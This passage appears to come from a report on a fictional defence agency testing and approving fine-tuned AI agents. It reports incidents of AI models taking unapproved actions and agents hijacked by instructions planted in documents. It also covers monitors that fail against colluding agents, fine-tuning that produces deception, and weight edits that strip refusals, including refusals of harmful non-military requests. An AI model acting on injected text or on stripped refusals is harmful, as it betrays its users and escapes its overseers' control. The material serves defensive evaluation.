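
The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks until security practices, tests and standards mature. Read literally, this advice rules out most of what the fictional agency wants to do. It is also awkward for governments whose armed forces are already buying agents for classified networks. The guidance doesn't cover removable media or transfers between classified and unclassified networks, so a defence organisation can't rely on it alone.

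The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) tells organisations not to use the open-source version of OpenClaw on mission-critical systems or systems that handle sensitive data. It does not rule out hardened versions such as NemoClaw, but says buyers should check for themselves whether these meet their security needs.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice in August after several incidents in which AI models took unapproved actions. The NCSC recommends sandboxing, human oversight and tight access controls, and formal guidance will eventually replace this advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

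These documents recommend mostly the same safeguards but don't measure how much each one helps. If the fictional agency goes ahead anyway, a named official should accept the risk in writing. The agency could start with an agent that reads only public port news and can't send anything, then let it draft messages for an analyst to send. The agency would give it access to compartment A later, and might never find it worthwhile to let it send messages outside the agency.

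## Testing, approving and repairing the adapted system

A publisher's safety results apply to the weights it released. They may no longer hold once the fictional agency fine-tunes those weights or attaches an adapter, because it is then running a different model. Late in training, developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and some teach it to resist planted instructions in a similar way. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-5 series and a version of Meta's Llama 3 among the models trained to resist such instructions. Fine-tuning may adjust the same weights again, so it could plausibly undo some of this training by accident.

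### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open-weight models on harmless everyday instructions and answers. They then sent the models harmful requests and had another model judge the replies. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, along with its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Fine-tuning | Unsafe replies to harmful requests | MMLU score |
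|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA adapter, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA adapter, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Training all the weights on 5,000 examples brought the knowledge score close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the settings were harsh and any developer would notice the damage. The adapter trained on 5,000 examples is more worrying because it gave unsafe replies seven times as often as the original model, while its knowledge score fell by only about three points. With an adapter trained on the same number of examples, the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, had a much smaller rise in unsafe replies, from 7.3% to 9.1%.

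The damage was easy to repair. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, training the model on ten refusals brought unsafe replies back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 refusals were enough. Guo and colleagues explain this by showing that the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests internally, but its last layers no longer turn this into a refusal. The agency could therefore add a few refusals at the end of its own training, then check that the model hasn't started refusing legitimate work.

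Other studies differ on the size of the effect. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training adapters on school mathematics substantially weakened refusals. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) found that harmless data raised the success rate of attacks by at most 2.5 percentage points, while legal and cybersecurity data had larger effects. EdgeRunner AI's fine-tuning on military material hardly changed its model's refusals of military questions. The effect seems to depend on the model, the data and the training settings, so the agency has to measure it for its own system.

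### Agents that become more capable and less careful

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models on recordings of agents completing ordinary tasks. After training, Llama 3.1 8B carried out 61.9% of a set of harmful web tasks, up from 23.8%, and its refusal rate fell from 31.8% to 7.9%. Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash was trained on programming tasks, and its refusal rate for harmful ones fell from 19.9% to 3.2%.

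The agents completed more harmful tasks after training partly because they had become more skilled. Before training, Llama completed only 2.4% of ordinary web tasks, so it would have failed at many harmful ones too. Qwen2.5-7B refused more harmful tasks after training, yet completed four times as many. An agency that has relied on its agent's lack of skill to prevent damage will lose that protection when it trains the agent to do its job.

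Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's resistance to injected instructions. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) fine-tuned seven models on cybersecurity data and scored their security from 0 to 1. For prompt injection, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.95 to 0.15, and the other six also got worse. Llama's accuracy on 10,000 cybersecurity questions rose from 71% to 89%, so a buyer who tested only accuracy would have missed the decline. The training data deliberately included malicious examples, which makes this a harsh case, though a military cyber unit might well have similar data. The study also sent attack prompts straight to the models, so it didn't test how agents handle instructions hidden in documents.

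### Narrow training and broader misbehaviour

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming.

Attempts to reproduce this have had mixed results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23.1 percentage points, but found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open models, in which well under 1% of answers were misaligned. The two open models that showed a consistent effect are very large, so an agency using a 30-billion-parameter model may be at less risk.

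Carelessly prepared data is a more ordinary cause of such problems than insecure code. When Liu and colleagues trained models on clean data with 1% wrong medical answers mixed in, dishonesty on a separate test rose by about 30 percentage points in Qwen3-235B and 24 in Seed-OSS-36B. These increases are relative to the unmodified models, so they include any effect of training on the clean data.

The effect also depends on how the training data presents harmful material. In the original experiment, most of the effect disappeared when the request for insecure code gave an educational reason. An agency that trains on examples of malware or enemy deception should therefore state in each example why an analyst needs the material. This may not remove the effect completely, since one of the later studies still found more misalignment than in the unmodified model.

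### The military case for removing some refusals

Armed forces also have reasons to want fewer refusals. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI argue that soldiers deal with violence by profession and must understand terrorist tactics to defend against them, so a model must not refuse their legitimate questions. Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that a model might treat as unsafe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0% of them, and EdgeRunner 20B, the company's military version of that model, refused 96.7%. Of 31 public models, DeepSeek R1 answered the most, at two-thirds.

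By contrast, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and no model refused more than 1.7% of them. The two results are compatible because FitzGerald and colleagues chose questions that models were likely to refuse, while Johns and colleagues screened theirs to avoid violence. Neither study measured how often models refuse a random sample of soldiers' questions.

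EdgeRunner AI then edited its model's weights to suppress the internal pattern associated with refusing. A moderate edit raised the share of the veterans' questions that the model answered from 3.0% to 69.5%, while its military task scores fell by 2% on average. A stronger edit raised the share to 93%, but the scores fell by 14%.

The edit also reduced refusals of harmful requests unrelated to the military. The researchers adjusted the edit using harmful non-military requests, and the model refused 95% of these after the lightest edit, 57% after the moderate one and 10% after the strong one. Because the edit targeted these requests directly, the figures may overstate the damage to other refusals. FitzGerald and colleagues want military models to keep many safety behaviours, such as not revealing personal information, but their published results don't show whether the edited model kept them.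 They regard editing as a stopgap and would prefer to train a military model without the unwanted refusals from the start.

Training a model to answer particular questions carries a similar risk. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies when training a model to answer harmless requests it wrongly refuses also makes it comply with harmful ones. Before changing anything, the agency should therefore write one list of requests the system must answer and another of requests it must refuse, such as one to remove classification markings from a report. A change that improves results on the first list is acceptable only if results on the second stay the same.

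### Testing before and after adaptation

The agency should run every test on both the base model and the adapted one, using the same runtime, documents, tools and permissions, to find out what its own training changed.

| Test | What staff do | What they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | Give both versions real tasks with answers that analysts have agreed on | Correct answers, false citations and results on the two lists of requests |
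| Leakage of planted secrets | Measure the exposure of invented codes planted in the training data | Exposure in the adapted model, against the base model, which never saw the codes |
| Access across compartments | Log in with each combination of approvals and ask the same questions | Any name, code or passage from a forbidden compartment |
| Hijacking through documents | Put harmless test instructions in newsletters, emails and tool results | How often the agent attempts the planted action, and how often it succeeds |
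| Unauthorised tool use | Request actions outside the task, and send forbidden calls straight to the runtime | Calls attempted, calls blocked and ordinary tasks completed |

Staff can test the runtime's permission check without the model by sending forbidden calls straight to the runtime. If only a cautious model's refusal prevents a forbidden call, the check isn't working. Staff can run thousands of these calls quickly, and a correctly written check should block every one.

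The hijacking test has to deliver attacks through the same routes that text takes to reach the agent in real work. *TRACER* (2026) tested a small model with the same malicious text delivered in two ways. The attack succeeded 18% of the time as a follow-up message, the form the model had been trained to resist, and 53% of the time as a retrieved document. A supplier that tests its product only by typing attacks into the chat window could therefore miss most of the risk.

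As a rough guide, injected instructions compromised an average of 19.6% of runs across the models in *INFUSE* (2026). The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano, so the agency can't assume that a more capable base model is safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of only 3.2%, but a spending limit cut many of its runs short. Staff should count unfinished runs separately, because stopping early doesn't show that an agent resisted the injected instructions.

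Security results also need to appear beside the completion rate for ordinary tasks, because an agent that does nothing would pass every security test. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports both for multi-agent systems. Monitoring each action cut a compromised agent's attack success rate by 60 percentage points in one programming test, but gave no measurable protection when agents colluded. None of the four defences tested worked against every threat, so the agency needs a separate result for each threat.

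Small test sets can miss a real change. If adaptation doubles the hijack rate from 5% to 10%, for example, staff need about 430 runs on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level.

### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose the adapted system completes 300 hijacking tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is

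p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

With no failures in 300 runs, the agency can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. If its 500 users each give the system four tasks a day, or 2,000 in total, a 1% rate would mean 20 failures a day. One failure in the 300 runs would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%, or 32 failures a day.

As a rule of thumb, n clean runs rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n. Staff would need about 6,000 clean runs to show that the system fails less than once a day, and about 180,000 to show that it fails less than once in 30 days.

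The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one attack may all fail for the same reason, so they provide much less evidence than 300 different attacks. An adversary won't choose attacks at random, and will repeat any that work. But if only a few of the 2,000 daily tasks involve a hostile document, there would be far fewer than 20 hijackings.

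Even 180,000 test runs provide little evidence of how the system would handle an attack nobody has tried, which is another reason to put the most important limits in program code.

### Approval to operate

A US government system normally needs an authorisation to operate before it handles real data. Under NIST's Risk Management Framework, a senior official reads a description of the system, an assessment of its security controls and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The official then accepts the remaining risk, sets conditions or refuses. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a successor to the framework, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which relies more on automated checks and continuous monitoring.

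An agency can reuse part of an existing approval, such as the one for the cloud its platform runs on. Salesforce said in August that Missionforce, the military version of its agent platform, had received Level 5 authorisation (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks*). Such an approval doesn't show how an agent will behave after a customer connects new tools or fine-tunes the model.

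The official should therefore approve a specific combination of base model, adapter, standing instructions, tools and permissions, and list the changes that require new tests.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New base model, new adapter or new training data | All five |
| Compressed copy of the model | All five, on that copy |
| Standing instructions or chat template | Task accuracy, hijacking and tool use |
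| New tool or wider permission | Hijacking and tool use |
| New source of documents | Hijacking and access across compartments |
| New compartment or group of users | Planted secrets and access across compartments |
| Security fix to the runtime | Access across compartments and tool use |

Fine-tuning on new data requires the full set of tests, even if the data looks harmless, because fine-tuning can activate a backdoor. In *All-in-One* (2026), general text activated a backdoor within 100 steps, while programming examples had little effect.

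Running all five tests by hand every time would tempt staff to postpone updates. The agency could have the official approve an automated test procedure with fixed pass marks. A new adapter that passes could then go into use without further approval, but the official would still decide what to do about failures and new kinds of tool.

The US is still developing standards for securing these systems. In August 2025, NIST proposed adding AI guidance to SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, with separate guidance for adapting generative models, single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026, CAISI asked companies and researchers how to secure agents against planted instructions and compromised models, and how to limit and monitor their access. In February, a NIST concept paper covered how to give agents identities and how to authorise and record their actions.

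These documents mostly extend familiar controls to AI: knowing what is running, restricting what it can reach, logging what it does and preparing for incidents. They don't set a pass mark such as a maximum hijack rate, so the approving official has to choose one and justify it. The contractor framework required by section 1513 could make some requirements binding on suppliers.

### Logs that let an auditor reconstruct an action

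Suppose an agent sends the planning staff a message with a wrong date for the fuel depot's closure. An auditor needs to find out whether the date came from a document, the adapter or the model's own error, and who approved the message. SP 800-53 asks for records that show what happened, when and where, the source, the outcome and the identities involved. For an agent, that has to include the following:

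| Record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Analyst 212, through agent 14, port-news task, 09:14 |
| Model | Base model 2.1, hash 9f3c…, with adapter 4, hash b61a… |
| Instructions and settings | Template 2.1, agency instructions version 12 |
| Retrieved documents | Newsletter passage 8 (outside material), reports A-1107 and A-2230 |
| Model output | Full text, including the tool call |
| Runtime decision | Message to planning staff allowed under rule set 31 |
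| Approval | Duty officer 40, who saw the recipient and full text, 09:21 |
| Result | Delivered 09:21 |

The log should keep the model's output, because running the same request again may not reproduce it. Many systems choose words partly at random, and small numerical differences between machines can change an answer even when that randomness is off. If the model writes out its reasoning, the auditor can use it as a clue, but it may not match what caused the tool call.

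These logs are among the agency's most sensitive files because they contain passages from restricted reports and show which analysts are working on which subjects. A complete log for all users combines material from compartments A, B and C, so only the 20 people approved for all three could read it. The agency can keep the text of each request inside its compartment and give a central team only times, version numbers and document identifiers. Even this reduced log would show an intruder that interest in one harbour had suddenly increased.

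Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check the tests. EdgeRunner AI keeps most of its test sets private, so foreign researchers and most academics can't repeat the main results. FitzGerald and colleagues do share one set of 1,047 machine-written questions, but many are unrealistic.

An agency can get some independent review by asking another cleared organisation to run the tests with attacks of its own. It can also build a public version of the system, using the same base model, runtime and training method but unclassified documents, and invite outside experts to attack it. They could find faults in the permission checks or the training method, but would miss any side effect of the secret data. The agency would also have to fix each fault they published in the secret system before an adversary used it.

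### A spill from compartment C into the adapter for A

Suppose that six weeks after approval, staff discover that 40 of the 12,000 documents used to train the adapter for compartment A came from compartment C. Between 220 and 280 users are approved for A but not for C, and any of them may have received an answer that drew on those 40 documents.

Under the SP 800-53 control for spills, an organisation identifies the information involved, alerts the right people by a channel the spill hasn't reached, isolates the affected system, removes the information and checks whether it has reached other systems. The agency would first switch off the A adapter, leaving its users with the base model and filtered retrieval. It would then search for copies of the adapter in backups, on laptops and in any merged version, and use the logs to find answers that may contain C material. Some of those answers may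 already be in reports, memory notes or training data for another model.

Staff then have to repair the model itself.

| Remedy | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the adapter | Everything the adapter learned, from both A and C | Other copies, and answers already given |
| Retrain without the 40 documents | Their influence on the new adapter, if the new data is clean | The same, plus the cost of training and testing |
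| Machine unlearning | The model's tendency to reproduce the selected material | Possibly the material itself, in a form that later training can bring back |

After deleting the adapter, the agency can train a replacement from the unchanged base model on the other 11,960 documents. It must not start from the old adapter, because the 40 documents still influence its weights. If the agency had fine-tuned all the base model's weights instead, it would have to restore a copy saved before that training and retrain every adapter built on the contaminated version.

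Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as though it had never seen certain data. A common method trains the model to give the unwanted text a lower probability while keeping its other abilities. This is quicker than retraining a large model from scratch, but the unwanted information can return. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used several methods to unlearn a set of facts and then retrained the models on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the rest.

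Compressing a model can restore facts it was made to forget, without any further training. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness. The models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83% after compression to 4 bits per weight. An agency that applied unlearning to the model on its server and then compressed it for laptops might make much of the C material recoverable again.

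The 88% figure may be too pessimistic for this spill, because it concerns facts from the models' original training, and Deeb and Roger warn that facts learned during fine-tuning appear easier to remove. Even so, the agency could not prove that the C material had gone. Unlearning is a reasonable temporary measure for a model that would take weeks to retrain, provided only people approved for C can use it in the meantime. An adapter trained on 12,000 documents is quick enough to retrain that there is little reason to risk leaving C material in it.

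The agency could have caught this mistake before training by comparing the training files with the list of C documents. Planted codes offer a second check. If one in 50 C documents carries an invented code, the chance that at least one of the 40 stray documents has one is about 55% (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). High exposure of a C code in the A adapter would then reveal the spill before any user saw an answer, although a code that appeared only once in training might not stand out.
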